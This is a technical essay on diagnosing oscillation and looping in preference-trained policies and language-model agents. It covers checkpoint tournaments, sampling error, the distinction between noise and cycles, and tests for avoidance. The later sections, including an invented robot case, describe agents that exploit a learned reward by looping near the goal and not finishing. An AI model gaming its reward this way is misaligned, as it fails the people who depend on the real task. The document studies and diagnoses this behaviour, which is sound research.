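A steadily improving policy beats all its earlier checkpoints, the oldest ones most often. The next table compares this pattern with that of a cycling policy. The cycling policy has *a* = 0.3 and shares that move between 13 and 53 per cent. The improving policy's score rises by a fixed amount each round, set so that both policies have the same win rate against the previous checkpoint.

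| Rounds back | Cycling policy wins | Improving policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| 9 | 46.9% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 50.0% | 67.9% |

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can't tell these policies apart. Training for the board game Go sometimes uses this kind of test. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), each newly trained network plays 400 matches against the current best network before replacing it. If the new network only had to win more often than it lost, a cycling policy could keep passing forever.

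A policy might also alternate between getting better and worse, for example because its optimiser is unstable. It would beat its bad checkpoints and lose to its good ones, however long ago they were. If one score per checkpoint explains the results, the log-odds at each lag average to zero over complete swings, whereas in a preference cycle they follow the sine wave.

One could also split the whole table of results into a rating for each checkpoint and a cyclic remainder. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* makes a similar split for answers, but applying it to checkpoints is only a suggestion.

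The judge has to compare answers directly, using the same preferences that produced the training data. Comparing checkpoints by their average reward can't reveal a cycle, because averages always form a ranking.

Even with a suitable judge, a cycle among checkpoints doesn't prove a cycle among answers. Suppose nine answers have qualities from 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the better one. One checkpoint gives answers 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Training shouldn't keep a policy in this cycle, because answer 9 is the best reply to all three checkpoints, but the answers themselves are worth testing for a cycle too.

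### Checkpoint tournaments in games and image generation

Researchers who train game-playing agents already use this test. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) trained agents on ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, in which the agents could remember the last three rounds. The researchers saved a checkpoint after each of 100 policy updates and played every pair of checkpoints against each other.

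When the agent trained only against its current self, each checkpoint beat the ones just before it but alternately won and lost against older ones. No checkpoint was clearly the best, and many tied for the largest weight in the minimax winner, at about 3 per cent each. When the agent trained against opponents drawn evenly from its whole history, the cycle disappeared, and most checkpoints beat most of their predecessors. Drawing more heavily on recent opponents brought the cycle back. This fits the idea that old data weakens the feedback, though no reward model was involved.

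A third agent trained only against the later half of its history. It tended to beat those opponents but lost to checkpoints from just before that half. It seems to have forgotten how to beat opponents that it no longer met. These losses could be mistaken for a cycle, but in a regular cycle they would always start the same number of checkpoints back. Here that distance grows with training, from about 20 checkpoints at checkpoint 40 to about 40 at checkpoint 80.

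Hernandez and colleagues also compared whole sets of checkpoints and were surprised to find that the cycling agent's set did about as well as the others, or better. They suggest that the agent had quickly learned to play rock, paper and scissors, and that almost any strategy in this game is a mixture of the three. A policy that cycles can therefore still produce a useful set of checkpoints.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) used the same kind of test on a simulated badminton player, with 30 saved opponents and 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always, and Ding says the exceptions may reflect cyclic relations between playing styles. Training mostly against recent opponents stopped improving the player's rating after about 3 million steps. With a broader pool of old opponents, the rating kept rising until 5 or 6 million steps, on average over five seeds.

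Those ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, so they have the same weakness as a reward model. If checkpoints form a regular cycle and all play each other over complete turns, they all get the same rating, and the flat curve looks like that of a policy that has stopped changing. A rating curve can't show whether the badminton player's plateau was a cycle or, as Ding suggests, overfitting to a narrow style, so the full table of results is more useful.

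Checkpoint tournaments also work outside games. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 checkpoints from one training run of an image generator and its discriminator, the network trained to tell generated images from real ones. A generator won whenever a discriminator misjudged an image. The resulting ratings tracked progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality, even when the researchers left out matches between checkpoints far apart in training.

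Leaving out matches between distant checkpoints saves a lot of computation, but it can hide a cycle. If the cycle takes 12 rounds and each policy plays only checkpoints from the previous five, it beats them all. Ratings would then rise steadily for as long as training continued.

### Sampling error and checkpoint spacing

When the score is close to even, a match of *n* comparisons has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 98/√*n* percentage points. The margin is about 7 points for Ding's 200 rallies and 18 points for the 30 games per pairing that Hernandez and colleagues played. Their table also came from a single run, although they say that run was typical of many.

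These margins are a problem because cycling policies usually beat each other only narrowly. On the full-size orbit described above, the average win rate peaks at about 56 per cent, against checkpoints from three or four rounds earlier, so a single match of 200 comparisons could easily miss the advantage. Pooling 50 pairs of checkpoints, each pair three rounds apart and compared 200 times, reduces the margin to about 1 point.

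Small orbits are much harder to detect from win rates, because the advantage over 50 per cent shrinks with the square of the swing. When shares move by only 5 points either way, the peak win rate is about 50.2 per cent, and it would take roughly 250,000 comparisons to reduce the margin of error to 0.2 points. Counting answers takes far fewer samples, since a thousand from each checkpoint are enough to measure a share near one third to within 3 points.

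The spacing of checkpoints can also mislead. With a 12-round period:

- Saving every 12 rounds makes the policy look as if it never changes.
- Saving every 11 rounds makes each checkpoint lose to the one before it, so the policy seems to be getting steadily worse.
- Saving every 6 rounds makes every match a tie.
- Saving every 3 rounds or fewer captures the pattern.

Developers won't know the period in advance, and it could be as short as four rounds, so they should save the policy after every round if they can. They should also continue training for at least two full cycles, to tell a lasting cycle from one that is dying out.

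In a language model, each prompt can have its own cycle. If the prompts are at different points in their cycles, the overall share of each style of answer may hardly change. Win rates by lag avoid this problem when the periods are similar, because they depend only on the number of rounds between checkpoints. But prompts without a cycle dilute the result. If only 1.6 per cent of prompts have a cycle, as in the HelpSteer simulations, a 6-point advantage shrinks to 0.1 points. The test is therefore more practical on prompts where separate measurements have already found a cycle.

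### Variance and distance

In their simulations, Chen and colleagues used the variance of each answer's probability over time, which shows whether a policy has settled. But the variance doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints, so it can be the same for a cycle, a slow drift and random jitter.

The distance to earlier checkpoints does depend on order. On a regular orbit, the distance between the current policy and the one k rounds back is

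2r · |sin(180° · k/T)|.

When a policy cycles, its distance from an earlier checkpoint grows for half a cycle, then shrinks back to zero by the end of the cycle. A policy that drifts in one direction moves steadily further from its earlier checkpoints, and one that wanders at random also tends to move away, though more slowly. For a language model, developers could measure this distance by recording the probability each checkpoint assigns to a fixed set of answers.

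Distance and win rate are most useful together. If the policy cycles every 12 rounds, it ties with the checkpoints from 6 and 12 rounds back. Distance shows that the checkpoint from 12 rounds back is the same as the current policy, while the one from 6 rounds back is as different from it as any checkpoint on the orbit. But distance can't show why the policy returned, since an unstable optimiser might also bring it back.

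### Oscillation without a cycle

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) found oscillation in a language model trained on preferences with no built-in cycle. They trained Llama 3.2-3B for three rounds of DPO. After each round, the policy wrote new answers, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored them to pick the winners. Fu and Xue then swapped the winner and loser in a randomly chosen share of the pairs. If they swapped fewer than half, the higher-scoring answer still won more often than not, so the underlying preferences formed a ranking.

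With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, they report strong oscillation in the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the policy's win rate against the model from before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano:

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
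| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |

At 10 and 30 per cent, the win rate rises and then falls, which could easily be mistaken for part of a cycle. Fu and Xue attribute the fall to errors that build up because each round uses the previous policy as its reference. The win rate keeps rising in the clean-label row, which supports their explanation. Three rounds are also too few to tell whether the policy returned to earlier behaviour.

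The training set-up makes the effects of noisy labels harder to distinguish from those of a real cycle. Training replaced the reference completely every round and compared answers from the current policy. Under Chen and colleagues' theory, a real cycle would be unstable in those conditions at any update strength. A developer who saw these curves after training on a dataset with suspected cycles might well blame the cycles, even though noisy labels could have produced the same curves.

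As a remedy, Fu and Xue used a weighted average of all earlier policies as the reference. At 10 per cent noise, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7 to 68.4 per cent. A steadier reference should also weaken a real cycle, so the improvement doesn't show what caused an oscillation.

### Interventions that identify the cause

To find the cause, developers can restart training from a checkpoint in the middle of an oscillation and change one thing at a time.

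Freezing the reward model is the most direct intervention. If the swings continue, refitting can't be causing them, and the optimiser probably is. If they stop, the cause could be either a preference cycle or noise that changes with each new batch of labels. To tell which, developers could freeze the reward model at three points a third of a turn apart and train a policy against each. If the cause is a cycle, the three runs should end up favouring C, B and A, and each policy should beat one of the other two and lose to the other. If the cause is noise, a judge should usually be able to rank the three policies. These runs should be short, because training against a frozen reward model also encourages overoptimisation.

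Fixing the reference is a less decisive test, because it should dampen noisy training as well as a cycle. The cycle's period is more informative. If the updates are strong enough for a cycle to survive with a fixed reference, each full cycle should take fewer rounds than before, approaching four when the swings are small. There is no reason to expect this shortening from noise or a high learning rate.

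Adding off-policy data should instead lengthen the period. In the 12-round example, replacing half of the on-policy comparisons with off-policy ones lengthens the period of a small swing to about 22 rounds and makes the swing shrink by about 6 per cent a round. Developers should keep the total number of comparisons the same, because extra data would also reduce noise and they couldn't tell which change had helped.

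Two further changes target the other explanations. Collecting more votes on each pair reduces noise without changing the preferences. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps makes the optimiser more stable but still moves the policy about as far each round.

| Change | If preferences are cyclic | If labels are noisy | If the learning rate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward model | Swings stop, at an answer that depends on the moment of freezing | Swings mostly stop | Swings continue |
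| Fix the reference | Swings shrink, or continue with a shorter period | Swings shrink | Swings continue |
| Replace half the on-policy data | Swings slow down and shrink | Little change | Swings continue |
| Collect more votes per pair | Swings continue | Swings shrink | Swings continue |
| Halve the learning rate, double the steps | Swings continue | Swings continue | Swings shrink or stop |

The swings may have more than one cause. A preference cycle too weak to keep a policy moving by itself could still turn random errors into regular-looking swings. In that case, both more votes and more off-policy data should help.

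A limited search found no published study that used any of these interventions to diagnose a policy trained on a reward model fitted to known cyclic preferences. It also found none that used checkpoint tournaments, distances between checkpoints or tests of old reward models on new comparisons for this purpose. Researchers have used checkpoint tournaments in games and image generation, and Chen and colleagues have used variance in simulations with four answers. The rest are predictions from the theory, and the swings may be less regular in a real network than the formulas assume.

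## How can exploration be told from avoidance?

An agent that is still looking for its goal can behave much like one that avoids it. Both may return to the same places, finish late or run until the time limit. Exploration gathers information that later changes the agent's behaviour, while avoidance continues even when the agent already has the information it needs to finish. A robot that tries three locked doors and doesn't try them again is exploring. If it keeps walking past an open exit it has used before, it is avoiding the exit.

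Some agents are neither exploring nor avoiding, because they have lost the record of what they tried or can't work out what to do next. Developers can test for a lost record by changing the history the agent sees. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model that used software tools to complete tasks. They took 300 histories, each ending just before the agent's next action, and deleted the latest tool call and its result from a copy of each. The agent repeated that call 3.3 per cent of the time with the original histories and 48.8 per cent with the edited copies. Missing information can therefore cause a lot of repetition, but it isn't the only cause, since the agent still repeated itself in 29 per cent of tasks when it had its full history.

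### What to measure

Coverage is the fraction of reachable states that an agent has visited. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), experts who demonstrated a task with some information hidden covered more states than fully informed experts, as expected if they had to explore.

Coverage treats one visit the same as a thousand, so it helps to compute the entropy of the visits too. If p(s) is the share of steps spent in state s, the entropy is

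H = −sum over all states of p(s) · log p(s).

Suppose two agents each spend 100 steps in a building with ten rooms. One spends ten steps in each room, while the other spends 91 steps in one room and one step in each of the rest. Both have full coverage, but the first agent's visits have an entropy of 2.30 and the second's 0.50. *SUN* (2026) found that every method reached full coverage in gridworlds but that their entropies differed substantially.

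Overlap between attempts is also informative. *METTA* (2026) divides the number of maze cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes by the number visited in at least one of them. If the agent visits B, C and D in one episode and C, D and E in the next, the overlap is 2/4. High overlap is a bad sign while the agent keeps failing, but desirable once it has found the way.

Returning to a state can be useful, because the agent may go somewhere new from there. *TIDE* (2026) therefore counts only round trips that the agent repeats immediately. Suppose an agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again, back to A and then to C. The second trip to B and back repeats the first, so two of the five actions count and the Loop Ratio is 40 per cent. Chen, Singh and colleagues instead count a repeated tool call only if it returns the same result as before, however many steps came in between.

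Developers can easily compute the share of episodes that hit the time limit, but they should repeat the measurement with a longer limit. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent trying to solve a mechanical puzzle often used up its actions in repetitive loops, although it eventually broke out of them. A longer limit should help an agent like that, but not one that avoids finishing.

Developers should also record how each episode ended and how often the agent passed up a chance to finish. For example, they could count the episodes in which the agent came within one step of the goal and how often it then took that step. An agent that hasn't found the goal has few such chances, while an avoidant one may have many. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) uses a related measure, the share of visited states that lie on at least one successful path. Before the first success,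 this share is zero for both exploring and avoidant agents.

The last measurement is the gap between learned and true return. One saved copy of the reward model should score every checkpoint so that the scores are comparable. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps, which can shift the curve even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

The table shows how each measure is expected to change during training. These expectations follow from the definitions, and the last row applies only when the learned reward causes the avoidance.

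| Measure | Exploration | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rises, then levels off as the agent starts to finish | Levels off without more finishing |
| Entropy of visits | High, then falls as the agent settles on a route to the goal | Falls as visits concentrate away from the goal |
| Repeats that bring nothing new | Become rarer | Stay common or increase |
| Episodes that hit the time limit | Become rarer | Stay common, or increase after a fall |
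| Chances to finish that the agent passes up | Few once it has learned what the goal is | Many, even late in training |
| Learned and true return | Rise together, perhaps after a delay | Learned return rises while true return stalls or falls |

### When the measures mislead

Long episodes are correct in some tasks. In the version of Freire and colleagues' task where every step earns +1, the best agent alternates between two states until the ten-step time limit. It never enters the third state, yet it earns the highest possible true return.

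Testing on both the original task and the paired version, where every step earns −1, exposes a bias that testing on only one could miss. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning on both tasks. Two matched the expert on the task that favors long episodes but did worse than random on the one that favors short episodes. The third did the opposite.

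Revisits can also be necessary. In *SUN*'s pendulum task, the agent must swing back and forth to build momentum, so it passes through the same positions repeatedly. A software agent that checks whether a long job has finished may get the same answer many times. Chen, Singh and colleagues' rule would count every repeat as a loop.

Coverage can be a misleading measure of exploration, whether it is high or low. A shopping agent that keeps opening new pages of results sees more and more products but may never buy one. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) counts the products that appear in search results separately from those whose pages the agent opens. If the first number keeps growing while the second doesn't, the agent may be putting off a choice. Low coverage may be sensible when the space is very large. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) notes that covering such a space evenly can be impossible or extremely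 wasteful, and suggests counting only the states that demonstrators visit reasonably often.

All of these measures depend on what counts as the same state. If the log includes a clock, the agent never seems to return to an earlier state. If the log records only which room the agent is in, the agent seems to be standing still even when it is doing useful work there.

A filter can also hide repetition. When a filter refused repeated calls and returned their earlier results instead, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the filter. Developers should therefore log the actions an agent attempts as well as those it completes.

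### Evidence for the measures

Two studies from 2026 show that repetition is associated with failure in language-model agents. *TIDE* measured the Loop Ratio of 17 models in five environments. In FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle, all four models the study plotted succeeded more slowly and less often on tasks where they looped more. Many tasks with little looping also went badly, so a low Loop Ratio doesn't show that an agent is making progress. The largest models hardly looped.

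Chen, Singh and colleagues found a similar association in six models. On average, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more recent models, failed 48 per cent of its looping runs and 12 per cent of the others. The agents had to summarise their history to save space, which may be why even a capable model looped.

Neither study shows that looping causes the failures, because hard tasks could cause both looping and failure. Neither study tested whether a learned reward made the agents avoid finishing. The measures can therefore detect unproductive repetition, but using them to diagnose avoidance is still a proposal.

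### Switching exploration off

The easiest test is to run a saved policy without random actions. If it finishes, the random actions were causing the delay; if not, the problem is in the policy, though this test won't show why. Ibarz and colleagues' agents acted at random only 1 per cent of the time after the first 100,000 of 50 million steps, so random actions can hardly explain their loops late in training.

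Turning off a bonus for visiting new states doesn't immediately undo its effect on the policy, so developers have to continue training without it for a while. Some language models also loop more at low temperature, as the experiments on reasoning models showed, so removing randomness can cause the looping that developers are testing for. They should run those models at their usual temperature as well.

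An agent may also explore deliberately, without random actions. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) handles this by calculating how much reward an ideal player could get using only what the agent has discovered. Suppose the best possible return is 10, the ideal player could get 9 from the agent's discoveries, and the agent gets 2. Poor exploration accounts for 1 of the 8 missing points, and poor use of the discoveries accounts for the other 7. Such an agent could be avoidant or bad at planning. If the ideal player could also get only 2, the agent hasn't discovered enough to do better.

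### Adding up the reward round the loop

If the agent knows how to finish and doesn't, the next step is to check whether looping has the higher learned return. This needs no training. Developers cut one trip round the loop out of the log, score each step with the reward model and add up the discounted rewards. If the total is R, the trip takes L steps and the discount factor is γ, repeating it forever is worth

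R / (1 − γ^L).

They then compare this with the learned return from finishing, starting in the same state. The path to the goal can come from an earlier checkpoint or a demonstration. When outcomes are random, the agent may never repeat a loop exactly, so Knox and colleagues suggest using the average reward per step over the agent's long-run behaviour.

If the reward model scores looping higher than finishing, the reward model is the likely cause of the loop. A higher score for finishing suggests another cause, such as an agent that fails to keep track of its past actions. Knox and colleagues predicted failures from the best loop, which supports this test, but only in small gridworlds with simulated preferences. The score for finishing is also unreliable if the reward model's training data rarely included the goal.

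### Shifting the reward and retraining

Subtracting a large enough constant c from every step makes finishing worth more than looping. If finishing takes n steps, the two break even when

c = (value of looping − value of finishing) · (1 − γ) / γⁿ.

Developers can retrain the policy once with a slightly smaller constant and once with a slightly larger one. If the agent loops in the first run and finishes in the second, the difference in return explains the behaviour. If it loops in both, something else is probably the cause.

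The constant must come after any step that rescales the reward to average zero, or the rescaling will cancel it. The test also can't work if all episodes are equally long. Christiano and colleagues used episodes of equal length because an early ending can reveal the task. A very large constant is also uninformative because it can make an agent end the episode by any available means, including failure.

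Knox and colleagues tried a related correction, shifting the rewards in each state separately so that the best action always scored zero. In 90 gridworlds, this removed every difference between maximising total reward and taking the highest-scoring action. But they advise against using this correction in practice, because it can change which policy is best if people judge clips by their total reward. Using a constant shift to diagnose avoidance is a proposal based on the arithmetic.

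### Collecting new comparisons

The most expensive test is to show people clips of the agent looping next to clips of it finishing the task, add their choices to the data, and retrain both the reward model and the policy. The looping clips must show a full trip round the loop, because a shorter clip, such as the roughly 1.7-second ones Ibarz and colleagues used, can make a long loop look like progress.

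People's choices can show whether the reward model is wrong before any retraining. If they prefer finishing but the reward model scores looping higher, the reward model is wrong. If they prefer looping, the reward model has learned what they wanted, or at least what the clips made them want. Clips misled Ibarz and colleagues' annotators in this way when they favoured behaviour that only seemed to be exploration.

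Retraining then shows whether the new comparisons fix the behaviour. This needs a control run with the same number of ordinary comparisons added, since more data of any kind might help. Ibarz and colleagues compared frozen and updated reward models, and their results support the idea that new comparisons can help, but they didn't run this control. They also saw the true score drop temporarily while the learned return rose, even though new comparisons were still being added, so a brief gap between the two isn't enough for a diagnosis.

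Reducing loops through preference training doesn't prove that preferences caused them. Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs in which the first action to break a loop was preferred to the repeated one. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent. But much of the looping came from summarising the agent's history, which had roughly doubled that share before this training. The success rate barely changed, rising from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, so an agent can stop looping without completing more tasks.

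### An invented case

Suppose a simulated robot has to carry a box to a loading bay. An episode ends when it delivers the box or after 500 steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training steps | Floor covered so far | Loop Ratio | Episodes that hit the limit | Deliveries | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 300,000 | 85% | 8% | 35% | 65% | 7 |
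| 600,000 | 90% | 40% | 70% | 30% | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 85% | 97% | 3% | 21 |

Up to 300,000 steps, the robot's behaviour looks like exploration. It covers more of the floor, repeats itself little and delivers more boxes. After that, it delivers fewer and fewer boxes while its learned return triples. It used to deliver 65 per cent of its boxes, so it has probably already found the bay. The log shows it driving in a 20-step loop in front of the bay.

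The last checkpoint delivers only one box in 100 episodes even with random actions switched off, so random actions don't explain the missed deliveries. The reward model gives each step of the loop 0.05, so looping forever has a return of 5 with a discount factor of 0.99. Delivering the box from the same spot takes five steps and has a return of 3, so the robot gets a higher learned return by not delivering.

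The formula gives a break-even constant of about 0.021 per step. When the developers retrain with 0.015 subtracted, the robot still loops, but with 0.03 subtracted, it delivers. Annotators then compare 100 pairs of clips and prefer delivery in 94. That is close to unanimous, given that Ibarz and colleagues' human annotators made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. Adding 200 such comparisons and retraining raises deliveries to 90 per cent, while adding 200 ordinary ones changes little.

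The diagnosis is avoidance caused by a reward model that scores driving near the bay too highly compared with delivering. Nothing so far points to cyclic preferences.

### What it would take to blame cyclic preferences

An easy first check is to score the loop in both directions. One direction can score higher only if the reward depends on the moves themselves, not just on positions. If the hypothetical robot's loop scores 1.00 clockwise and 0.99 anticlockwise, a preference cycle can't account for much of the reward.

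Scores of 1.00 and −1.00 could indicate a cycle, but they could also mean that people prefer robots that drive forwards. The developers would need repeated votes on each pair of positions around the loop to check whether the preferences form a cycle and whether it usually goes the same way.

Researchers would also have to change the cycle and check whether the behaviour changes with it. Swapping the winner and loser in only the comparisons that form the cycle, then retraining everything, should make the robot circle in the opposite direction. Replacing them with comparisons based on one score per position, which can't form a cycle, should stop the circling. Each change needs several random seeds and a control that alters the same number of comparisons elsewhere. If the robot still circles the same way after these changes, something else is causing the loop, though the preference data may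 well contain a cycle.
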